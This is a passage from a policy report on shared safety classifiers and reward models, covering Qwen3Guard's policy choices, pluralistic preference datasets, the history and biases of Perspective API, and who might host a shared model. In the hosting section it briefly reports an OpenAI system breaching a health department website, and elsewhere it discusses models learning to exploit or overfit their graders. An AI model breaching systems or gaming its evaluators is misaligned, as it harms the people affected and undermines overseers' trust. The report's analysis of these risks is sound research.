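This may be partly an artefact. A reward model that gives all the options similar scores produces nearly even probabilities, so it will seem to match whichever group is most evenly divided. If the pattern is real, switching from one public reward model to another would do little to improve the match for groups that all of them match poorly. Elle also found no evidence that adding instructions to the prompt steered the reward models towards particular groups. All seven reward models date from around 2023, and newer ones may respond better.

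To learn what any of these preferences do to an assistant, an auditor would have to train one.

### Classifiers that disagree about policy

Two classifiers can label the same text differently because one made a mistake or because they follow different rules. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much the rules matter. Alibaba's classifier labels text as safe, unsafe or controversial, and a developer can choose whether to count "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table gives F1 scores on four public sets of prompts. F1 combines the share of a classifier's flags that match the dataset's labels with the share of harmful prompts it flags, and a perfect score is 100.

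| Classifier | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat | SimpleSafetyTests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 | 70.8 | 99.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5 | 79.5 | 53.8 | 99.5 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 69.0 | 80.5 | 72.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 91.4 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 76.0 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 97.4 |

WildGuard scores 18 points higher than Llama Guard 3 on Aegis and 7 points lower on OpenAI's moderation data. The two Qwen3Guard rows show the same model with one label treated differently. Switching from strict to loose lowers its score by 15 points on Aegis, whose annotators labelled strictly, and raises it by 12.5 on OpenAI's more permissive dataset. Neither mode is more accurate in general. A developer who picked a shared classifier by its average score would mostly be selecting for a policy that resembled the benchmarks'.

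The technical report found that labels were less consistent for prompts than for responses. It suggests that some datasets allow a borderline question, leaving the model to answer it safely, while others block it. This is mildly encouraging for sharing, because training rewards mostly depend on judging responses.

Alibaba based its "controversial" label on disagreement between classifiers rather than between people. The team had noticed that a classifier trained on a larger share of safe examples became more permissive. It split its training data in half, trained a strict and a loose classifier on each half by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, and had them label the other half. Examples on which the two classifiers disagreed became "controversial". The label therefore marks text near the boundary of one company's policy. Text that Alibaba's annotators always treated as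 unsafe would never get the label, even if people elsewhere disagreed.

### One company's political policy

One of Qwen3Guard's categories is "politically sensitive topics", which its policy defines as deliberately creating or spreading demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or harm society. Alibaba tested the category on its own set of 1,412 Chinese prompts, 862 of which it had labelled harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.6 in strict mode, while the other companies' classifiers scored between 5.7 and 48.3.

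Alibaba wrote the policy, labelled the test and trained its classifier to match, while its rivals had learned different policies, so their low scores don't show that they are bad at spotting political falsehoods. The one that scored 5.7 must have flagged no more than about 5% of the prompts that Alibaba called harmful. A classifier that flagged every prompt would have scored 75.8, well above all the rivals and slightly above the 72.3 of Qwen3Guard's own loose mode.

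The score therefore measures agreement with Alibaba's policy. Whether that policy is a reasonable rule against disinformation depends on which claims Alibaba counted as demonstrably untrue, and outsiders can't check this because the dataset is in-house. They could still run their own political prompts through the public weights, and anyone planning to train on Qwen3Guard should do this first. The guard-only reward in Alibaba's experiment was zero for "controversial" responses, so a developer who copied it would also be training on the strict version of the political policy.

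### Collecting more varied preferences

If existing models carry a narrow set of values, one remedy is to ask more people. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Participants chose among four chatbot responses to everyday requests. The researchers generated the responses with language models and selected some by hand to reflect opposing values on two scales that political scientists use to compare countries. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression.

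People varied widely within every country. The 21 language models in the study did not, and when they answered in English nearly all their responses were on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell in the region that the models covered. (A GPT-4o judge placed the models' responses on the scales, and it was right 80–91% of the time on responses with known labels.)

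This matters for reward models because annotators can only choose among the responses they see. If someone who has lost a relative wants a comforting religious message and all four candidates are secular, the dataset records a preference for one of the secular ones. Four ordinary samples from a model included a traditional response 15% of the time. Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

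The team then tested whether models could learn each set of values from the two kinds of data. Models fine-tuned on ordinary samples beat the original model only about as often as chance, even when the samples came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on the deliberately varied responses beat it about 70–90% of the time. Companies that pooled their existing preference data might therefore gain less variety than they expected, because their models write such similar responses.

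The resulting public dataset, Community Alignment, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how divided opinion is on a single question. A company could use the data to train separate reward models for different groups of users.

Training one shared reward model on it is harder to justify. Suppose 60% of people prefer a secular message of comfort and 40% a religious one. An accurate reward model would score the secular message $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points higher. Training then multiplies the odds of the secular message by $1.5^{\beta}$. A model that started out giving each message equally often would give the secular one 69% of the time with $\beta$ at 2, and 98% of the time with $\beta$ at 10. At the higher setting, the 40% would rarely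 get the message they prefer, even though the reward model represents their preferences correctly.

### Writing the reasons down

Unlike a reward model's score, OpenAI's CoVal dataset (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes people's reasons for preferring one response to another. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked responses to value-laden prompts, rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, and added criteria of their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

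The full version keeps criteria that contradict one another. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt. It is more coherent because it leaves out much of the disagreement, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

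In a second study using 140 of the prompts, people preferred the response with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of pairs. This accuracy is modest for a reward, but the scores are much easier to audit than a reward model's. An auditor who thinks a criterion is inappropriate can delete it and see whether the ranking of two models changes.

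Hitzig and colleagues describe some of the disagreements as irreconcilable and advise against treating the score as a target. A model trained on it might learn to write long answers that address each criterion only superficially. They recommend CoVal mainly for diagnosis, so it would be more useful for checking a shared reward model than for replacing one.

### Letting each developer supply the policy

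Another response is to share a classifier and let each developer write its own rules, as gpt-oss-safeguard allows. The case for this is strong. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) labelled the same 62 pairs of images under five policies, and the share that counted as unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. *Shieldstral* (2026), which introduces a small classifier of this type, points out that material suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental-health platform.

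But a classifier that accepts any policy may not follow it. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule from the policy, and asked models for a new verdict, which should have been "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a classifier built to follow user-supplied policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points.

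Llama Guard had a similar problem with the rules of the social network Bluesky. According to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), it often failed to flag insults and nudity that the policy explicitly defined, while the general-purpose Llama 4 applied the rule on insults correctly. Specialized safety training can apparently fix what a model flags as harmful so firmly that written instructions no longer change it. An auditor of such a classifier should therefore not only read the policy but also delete rules from it and check that the verdicts change.

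Long policies are difficult even for strong models. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, asked models to list every rule that a conversation had broken. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, got the list exactly right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. Exact lists are a harsh standard because the policies averaged about 20 rules, and a model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time would get a list of 20 right only 54% of the time. The results are less discouraging for a reward that only needs a verdict of safe or unsafe.

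### Could developers share a floor?

Many people who disagree about religion or politics agree that a chatbot should not help someone build a bomb. Developers might therefore share a classifier for a few severe harms and use their own rewards for contested values. Apertus's developers similarly used a public reward model only for uncontroversial prompts.

Some of the evidence supports this. On SimpleSafetyTests, every classifier in Alibaba's comparison except ShieldGemma scored at least 95, while scores on ToxicChat ranged from 51 to 83. Even the most permissive policy in the image study made exceptions for inciting violence and harassment. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which used the same group of participants as CoVal, found that these participants agreed about 80% of the time with a model that ranked responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The disagreements clustered around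 political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

One CoVal prompt shows how a floor might work. A user asks how to adopt a child from Guatemala with forged documents and bribes. Two versions of GPT-5 refused to give instructions. Their scores differed only because one explained the legal risks more fully and recommended local legal experts. A floor would cover the refusal, and each company could decide how much advice to add.

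However, the near-perfect scores on SimpleSafetyTests show only that the classifiers recognise blatantly harmful requests, not that they agree about a chemistry student's question or a thriller writer's. All 100 of the test's prompts are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would also score 100. Training also requires judging answers, which is harder. On HarmBench, most of the classifiers recognised nearly all the harmful requests, but their F1 scores on responses ranged from 60 to 87. Some of that spread is error that a better classifier could reduce, and some probably reflects different views of how much detail makes an answer dangerous.

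The survey evidence is also indirect. OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, and the five-country survey used everyday requests. Neither asked people at what point help with a virus or a weapon becomes unacceptable.

A floor would also need narrower definitions than current classifiers use. Qwen3Guard's violence category covers instructions for making weapons, but it also covers depictions of violence, so it would include many novels. Its sexual category covers any sexual description of a person. Qwen3Guard outputs the category of harm along with its verdict, so a developer could act on its flags for weapons and ignore those for politics. Cyberattacks are harder to separate because the harm can be severe, but security researchers legitimately need much of the same information.

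The claim therefore looks right for a short list of harms, provided that the definitions cover practical help with causing those harms rather than whole topics. Developers could test this first by having annotators in several countries label the same responses, including harmless ones that closely resemble dangerous ones. They could then share a classifier only for the categories where the annotators mostly agreed.

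## What happened when a field relied on one toxicity classifier?

Perspective API is the longest-running example of a safety classifier that a whole field shared. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. A program sends it text over the internet and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers soon began using the score to filter training data for language models, to reward the models during training, and to grade them afterwards. The service closes on 31 December 2026.

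### Why it spread

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) gives several reasons for the tool's success. It arrived when websites badly needed help, in the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. It was free, while some competing tools charged for each item. It took raw text, responded in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages. Google's backing, an early collaboration with Wikimedia and adoption by the *New York Times* gave it credibility. Jigsaw (2021) reported that it was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

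Perspective also became more useful as more people used it. Two widely used tests of language models, *RealToxicityPrompts* and Stanford's HELM, relied on its scores. Anyone with a new method for making models less toxic needed Perspective scores to compare their method with earlier ones, so even a more accurate classifier would have been a worse choice for most researchers.

Some users took Perspective's accuracy on trust. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) used it to label documents because it had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 on test sets. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic example above a random harmless one. This is an excellent result, but it only applies to text like that in the test sets. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress, in which Perspective's best F1 score for detecting political incivility was 33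 out of 100.

### What researchers used it for

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline for research on detecting toxicity or hate speech | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

Of these papers, 140 (58%) used Perspective as a research tool, so its errors passed into their results. The split is approximate because one author sorted the papers, mostly from short extracts, and a language model used as a cross-check gave the same type of use about 80% of the time.

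Many papers used the toxicity score to measure something else, such as hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models. The classifier may miss politely worded hate speech, such as an argument for expelling an ethnic group, and flag rude remarks that aren't hate speech, such as an insult to a referee. A chatbot that politely explains how to make a bomb could also get a low toxicity score.

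### One tool at every stage

The same classifier came to label data, filter training text, supply rewards and grade the finished models.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) used Perspective to sort 100,000 sentence openings from web text into toxic and non-toxic. To test a model, researchers usually have it continue each opening 25 times, then score the continuations with Perspective. One standard measure is the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

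In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at Google's AI lab DeepMind then used Perspective to filter training data. They trained models on C4, a large collection of web pages, after removing documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The team could have used its own classifier, but chose Perspective because it most closely matched the automatic test. The team did use its own classifier in a separate method that filtered the model's output, to avoid having Perspective both filter and grade. But it had trained that classifier on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw had released, so the two classifiers may well have shared errors.

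Other researchers used Perspective as a reward model. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) rewarded a model with one minus the toxicity score, and also tried scoring after every sentence so that the model could learn which sentence had raised the toxicity. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) trained a model with the same basic reward on 85,000 of the *RealToxicityPrompts* openings, then used Perspective to score its responses to 10,000 others. Because there was no held-out evaluator, this test could show whether the training carried over to new prompts, but not whether people would find the responses less toxic.

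Developers also graded models that had not trained on the score. Google, for example, tested its language model *GLaM* (2021) with *RealToxicityPrompts* and Perspective.

Using one tool for both filtering and grading hides its mistakes. Suppose a classifier misses coded insults and wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people. Filtering with it removes the harmless sentences from the training data but leaves the coded insults in. The trained model may then write coded insults, which the classifier misses again when grading it. The model also rarely mentions gay people, which improves its score.

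Without filtering, Welbl and colleagues' model produced at least one continuation that Perspective rated toxic for 44% of the non-toxic openings. The strictest training filter cut this to 17%, and adding the output filter cut it to 1%. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, and their average ratings roughly matched Perspective's, so the improvement was real. But after the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored above 0.75 were false alarms. Among continuations from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

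This could happen without overoptimisation, because false alarms make up a larger share of flags whenever real toxicity becomes rare. Jigsaw scaled its scores on a sample in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1 in that sample, the same score means a 25% chance of toxicity in text that is 10% toxic, and only a 3% chance in text that is 1% toxic. Once a model's output is that rarely toxic, lowering its score further mostly removes harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags.

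Perspective probably influenced evaluation more than it influenced the training data of leading models. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 well-known language models, only four of which had a toxicity filter. T5 used a list of banned words, Chinchilla used Google's SafeSearch, and LaMDA used its own classifiers. Hartmann and colleagues say that Perspective's errors spread into widely deployed models, but they acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on widely used models.

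### What the filter removed

With the strictest filter, Welbl and colleagues' model predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its accuracy at predicting a passage's last word fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of this decline may come from having less training data, since the filter removed 78% of the documents.

The damage was also uneven. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well, but afterwards it was worse on text about women. Its predictions also deteriorated more for text about marginalised ethnic groups than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Only 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in African-American English, so the model had few examples of it even before filtering.

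Longpre and colleagues ran a similar experiment with models of 1.5 billion parameters. Removing everything that Perspective scored above 0.3 left 61% of the data. The resulting model wrote less toxic text, as measured by Perspective, but was 2.7% worse on average at answering questions and worse at recognising toxic language. Having less data may explain part of the decline. However, a filter for low-quality text removed even more data and slightly improved the answers, so which text is removed also matters. Books, for instance, scored as unusually toxic but also as high in quality.

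Removing the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores, rather than the highest, improved question answering by 1.7% and produced the models that were best at recognising toxicity. So a developer who uses a shared classifier to filter out toxic text heavily might get a model that is less likely to write abuse but is also a poor safety judge.

### Dialects and languages

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One method roughly doubled perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but more than quadrupled it on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. With another method at its strongest setting,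 it was almost 400 times as high.

Hartmann and colleagues cite this study as evidence of what filtering with Perspective does, but the link is indirect. Xu and colleagues trained their methods on labels from Civil Comments and did not filter with Perspective. They attribute the bias to those labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and the groups' names with toxicity.

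Welbl and colleagues provide more direct evidence from having their unfiltered model continue tweets in both dialects. Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 72% of the tweets in African-American English and 59% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters found the two sets of continuations about equally toxic, so a developer who trusted Perspective's scores would have tried to fix a difference that came mainly from the classifier.

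The errors also varied by language. In *Toxic Bias* (2024), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and compared the toxicity scores. The median was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. A moderator who deleted every tweet scoring above 0.7 would have deleted about ten times as many in German as in English. Translation software can soften insults, so the team also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, with similar results. A few exact scores recurred, making up more than 10% of the German results, which suggests a fault in the model. The team could not find the cause because the model was closed.

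Perspective also scored some abusive language too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which it gave an abusive Hindi word a toxicity score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.

### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained the model behind Perspective from time to time without numbering the versions. It had a mailing list for announcements but said it could not tell users about every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored old text with Perspective to see whether the scores had changed.

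*RealToxicityPrompts* was released in September 2020, and Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in February 2023. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The team reports a net fall of 49% in toxic prompts, although its counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%. The benchmark was built with 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, but after rescoring only about 5,000 were in the top quarter.

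Many of the changes were improvements. The toxicity score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the question "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Scores for some prompts with creative swear words rose sharply. The newer model was probably more accurate, but researchers were comparing its scores with the older model's as if the same model had produced both.

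HELM had tested 37 language models at various times and kept each model's original score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023, the share of toxic responses changed for 13 models, causing 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and rose from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% but fell three places because others passed it. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the ranking was still a reasonable guide to them, but it was unreliable further down, where scores were close together.

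Relying on one classifier also affected comparisons between research methods. A method called UDDIA had an average worst-case toxicity of 33.2% when its developers published it, and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later. The developers had taken their figures for older methods from an earlier paper. After rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore every text they compare.

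From January 2027, nobody will be able to run Perspective. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says that AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool has fallen, and it is moving on to other problems. It is offering no direct help with switching to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published the scores they collected from Perspective between May and August 2026 for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. They dated each score because there was no version number to record. Researchers will be able to use the archive to compare new classifiers with Perspective on those texts, but not on any others.

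### What openness would have changed

In a 2021 announcement, Jigsaw called Perspective an "open source API", but outsiders could not download the production model or choose which version to use. Perspective is good evidence of what happens when many people rely on one classifier, but without that access it can't show how well open auditing works. Some of its failures also came from using it on web pages and language model output, when Jigsaw had built it to moderate comments.

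With downloadable weights, researchers could have kept using an old version after each update and continued scoring new text after the closure. Weights would also have helped Nogara and colleagues investigate the German scores. Tracing the dialect bias would have required records of who labelled the comments and what instructions they received, but Jigsaw did not fully publish those records.

Researchers chose to filter and grade with the same tool and to use a toxicity score to measure hate speech, and openness would not have stopped them. Publishing a flaw also doesn't guarantee that users will respond. Jigsaw reported early on that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and ran a public competition to reduce such bias, but adoption continued. Audits of a shared reference model could find similar problems and change just as little unless someone had to act on the findings.

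Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's failures are visible partly because Jigsaw published so much. Jigsaw released training data, bias tests and descriptions of its models. For example, *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how a new multilingual version worked and handled disguised insults, hateful emoji and text that mixed languages. Perspective's closed competitors published nothing comparable. Hartmann and colleagues' review also concentrates on known problems and may underrepresent cases where the tool worked well.

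If every developer had used a private classifier, many of the same errors would probably have occurred, and fewer people could have found them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries. All five missed hate speech that relied on coded language, and all wrongly flagged some replies that opposed hate and some slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. According to the 2026 review, academic classifiers were also biased against African-American English, and Perspective detected hate speech better than they did in realistic conditions, though it still did very poorly.

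### Ten requirements for a successor

The review derives five technical and five governance requirements from Perspective's failures:

| Requirement | What a successor should do | Problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give each release a permanent version, and record the model, data and metric behind every result | Jigsaw retrained it without notice |
| Validity | State what it measures, under what conditions, and where it stops applying | Researchers stretched a vague definition to cover hate speech and model safety |
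| Contextuality | Consider who is speaking, who is the target, and what came before | It scored text in isolation |
| Uncertainty | Give a score that reflects how much people agree | The score reflected the model's confidence |
| Multilinguality | Test and report each language separately | Accuracy varied widely between languages |
| Independence | Be open source, free of control by any one company, and separate from what it evaluates | One company controlled it, and researchers filtered and graded with it |
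| Transparency | Open its weights, training data and annotation rules to audit | Outsiders could measure bias but not trace it |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected, and keep a record of disagreement | It averaged away disagreement between annotators |
| Accountability | Have independent auditors test it continuously, and publish what changes as a result | Systematic errors could go undetected |
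| Sustainability | Draw funding from several institutions | The service ended when one funder left |

Most of these would also apply to a shared reference model. Hartmann and colleagues consider context only for abusive language, but it probably matters for other harms too. For instance, Beam's safety judge became more accurate on jailbreaks when it was given the intent behind the attack.

The review finds that no available classifier is both reproducible and valid by these standards. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so uses the same definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but users select the model by a name ending in "latest", and OpenAI can change which model that name refers to. Users can define harm in a prompt for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, but they rarely track prompt versions.

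Reproducibility seems fairly easy to achieve for these last two. Downloaded weights don't change, so researchers need only report which weights they used and publish the exact prompt. Validity is harder, because a classifier may not follow the policy in its prompt, as with DynaGuard. The review did not test any of these classifiers against its requirements, so its verdict is based mainly on how their makers document and provide them.

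Transparency conflicts with the need to keep some evaluators secret. Hartmann and colleagues recommend MLCommons as a model of independence, accountability and sustainable funding, but MLCommons runs AILuminate, whose secret judge would fail their transparency requirement. Publishing the training anchor and giving auditors confidential access to a separate evaluator, as suggested earlier, would ease this conflict. It would also keep training separate from grading, as required for independence.

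A training anchor needs regular updates, but its scores also have to be reproducible. The classifier's maintainer would have to keep every version available and identify which one produced each score.

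## Who should build, fund and control a shared model?

Perspective belonged to one company, so Jigsaw could retrain it without notice and then shut it down. A shared reference model could instead belong to an industry body, an independent non-profit or a public institution. Its host would need steady funding, access to developers' models, independence from the companies that train on it, and perhaps some power to make developers use it.

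### Four possible hosts

| Host | Funding | Technical access | Independence | Power to enforce use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single company | Its own revenue, while the project suits it | Full access to its own models, little to rivals' | Low | None over rivals |
| Industry body | Members' fees | Whatever members agree to share | Depends on who pays and who sits on the board | Can expel members or refuse certificates |
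| Independent non-profit | Grants and donations, often from AI companies | By invitation | Higher, if no donor dominates | None |
| Public institution | Taxes | By agreement, or by law | Free of the companies but exposed to politics | Can make use a legal requirement |

A company can move fastest because it doesn't need its rivals' agreement. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, it already had an internal tool and labels from its own experts. But rivals that used the model would be training on OpenAI's judgments. A non-profit looks more neutral, but it may still depend on AI companies for money even if it is legally independent. OpenAI and Google, for example, helped to form the non-profit ROOST.

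*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the borrowers who paid credit-rating agencies to rate their debt, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. The host of a shared model would face a similar conflict of interest. A lab that supplied a third of the host's budget could threaten to withdraw its funding whenever an update made the lab's products look worse, even if the host had no more lenient competitor.

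Access is also a problem, because companies let evaluators in at their own discretion, one release at a time. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit money and access together for several years, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. This would be especially useful for a training anchor, because its host has to keep finding out what its users' models have learned to exploit.

Public institutions can have the strongest powers. In November 2026 Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI system breached a health department website. The regulator would enforce legal standards on every leading AI company that wants to operate in the country (The New Indian Express, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). But a law that required training on a particular classifier would be hard to enforce, because regulators can't tell from a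 finished model which rewards shaped it. A law that required models to pass a test would be easier to enforce. A government that controlled a classifier's definition of disinformation could also influence what every chatbot says about that government.

No host does well on all four counts, so it makes sense to divide the work. Nguyen and colleagues propose that only funders outside the industry pay for the safety specifications, that labs fund the shared infrastructure, and that institutions with a record of serving the public interest run the evaluations.

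A shared classifier doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because its weights are both infrastructure and specification. Neutral funders could still pay for the written policy, the labellers and their instructions, while labs pay for engineers and computing power. Neutral funders should also have a say in the choice of base model, because it passes on values even though it looks like infrastructure.

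### Five routes to capture

A company can shape a shared model to suit its interests without a majority on the host's board, most directly by writing or interpreting the policy the model follows. For example, Alibaba wrote Qwen3Guard's rules on political topics, and anyone who trains a model on Qwen3Guard's verdicts adopts those rules.

Engineering has a well-documented case of capture through interpretation. In the 1970s a small company called Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its dominant competitor sat on the committee of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that interpreted the boiler code. He helped draft a question to the committee about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman implied in his reply that they were unsafe. The competitor's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying them. The US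 Supreme Court held the society liable in 1982, although the society had gained nothing from the scheme.

A subtler method is to choose the labellers. There seems to be no documented case of a company doing this to gain control of a safety classifier, but labellers have skewed classifiers by accident. For example, annotators unfamiliar with African-American English rated it as toxic. A company could get a similar effect on purpose by recruiting people who like its house style. In the earlier example about messages of comfort, strong training on even a 60–40 split among annotators made one kind of answer almost universal.

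The supplier of the base model gets an advantage even if it behaves perfectly. Malik and colleagues found that reward models often failed to improve a policy model from a different lineage, so a shared reward model built on Meta's Llama would probably suit Meta better than its rivals. The supplier may also control the licence. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out need Meta's permission to use it or anything built from it, including Skywork's best reward model.

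The timing of updates matters because a company that sees the next version early can train against it before its competitors can. Jigsaw's unannounced updates changed the ranking of models on HELM, though nothing suggests that Jigsaw timed them to help Google. Meta's private tests on Chatbot Arena are a clearer case of unequal access.

Finally, a company can support a standard that its rivals find costly to meet. If every developer must spend $20 million a year on compliance, the cost is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 40% for one with $50 million. A standard can also exclude a rival product. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipe in its electrical code. The proposal failed by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the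 steel companies had no immunity from antitrust law, after plastic pipe had been excluded from the code for years.

### The standards body that three labs are planning

The largest current plan for an industry body began with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposed a US body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms fund FINRA, and it polices them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

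Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog, funded mostly by industry, with a board that includes independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. Labs would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

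The federal part soon stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first.

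OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In late September a working group was still discussing candidates to lead SAFA and had not yet approached some of them.

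According to 李, SAFA would have four main tasks: supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, spelling out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certifying auditors. It would also set benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. As reported, the plan does not include publishing a reward model, safety classifier or reference policy for developers to train on.

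SAFA could still influence training. If its certified auditors all used the same classifier, every lab would have a reason to train against that classifier, or at least to pick the candidate model that it rated safest. Hassabis anticipated part of this problem. In his proposal, the tests would change perhaps every quarter. Labs would help develop them at first, but the body would eventually build its own held-out tests to prevent overfitting. Until then, the labs that helped would know more about the next tests than anyone else.

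The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models, and the group's members disagree about how much SAFA should add to that work. Membership is also undecided. Meta and many developers of open models would fall outside the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

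Some people in the industry worry that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers who had no part in writing its standards. The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere had already accused the dominant US labs of forming a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who gets to write them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A better-balanced board would partly meet that objection.

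The comparison with FINRA is also weaker without government involvement. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Stan reports that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without a law behind it, SAFA could probably do little more than withdraw a certificate or publish its criticism if a lab ignored its findings.

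### The Open Secure AI Alliance

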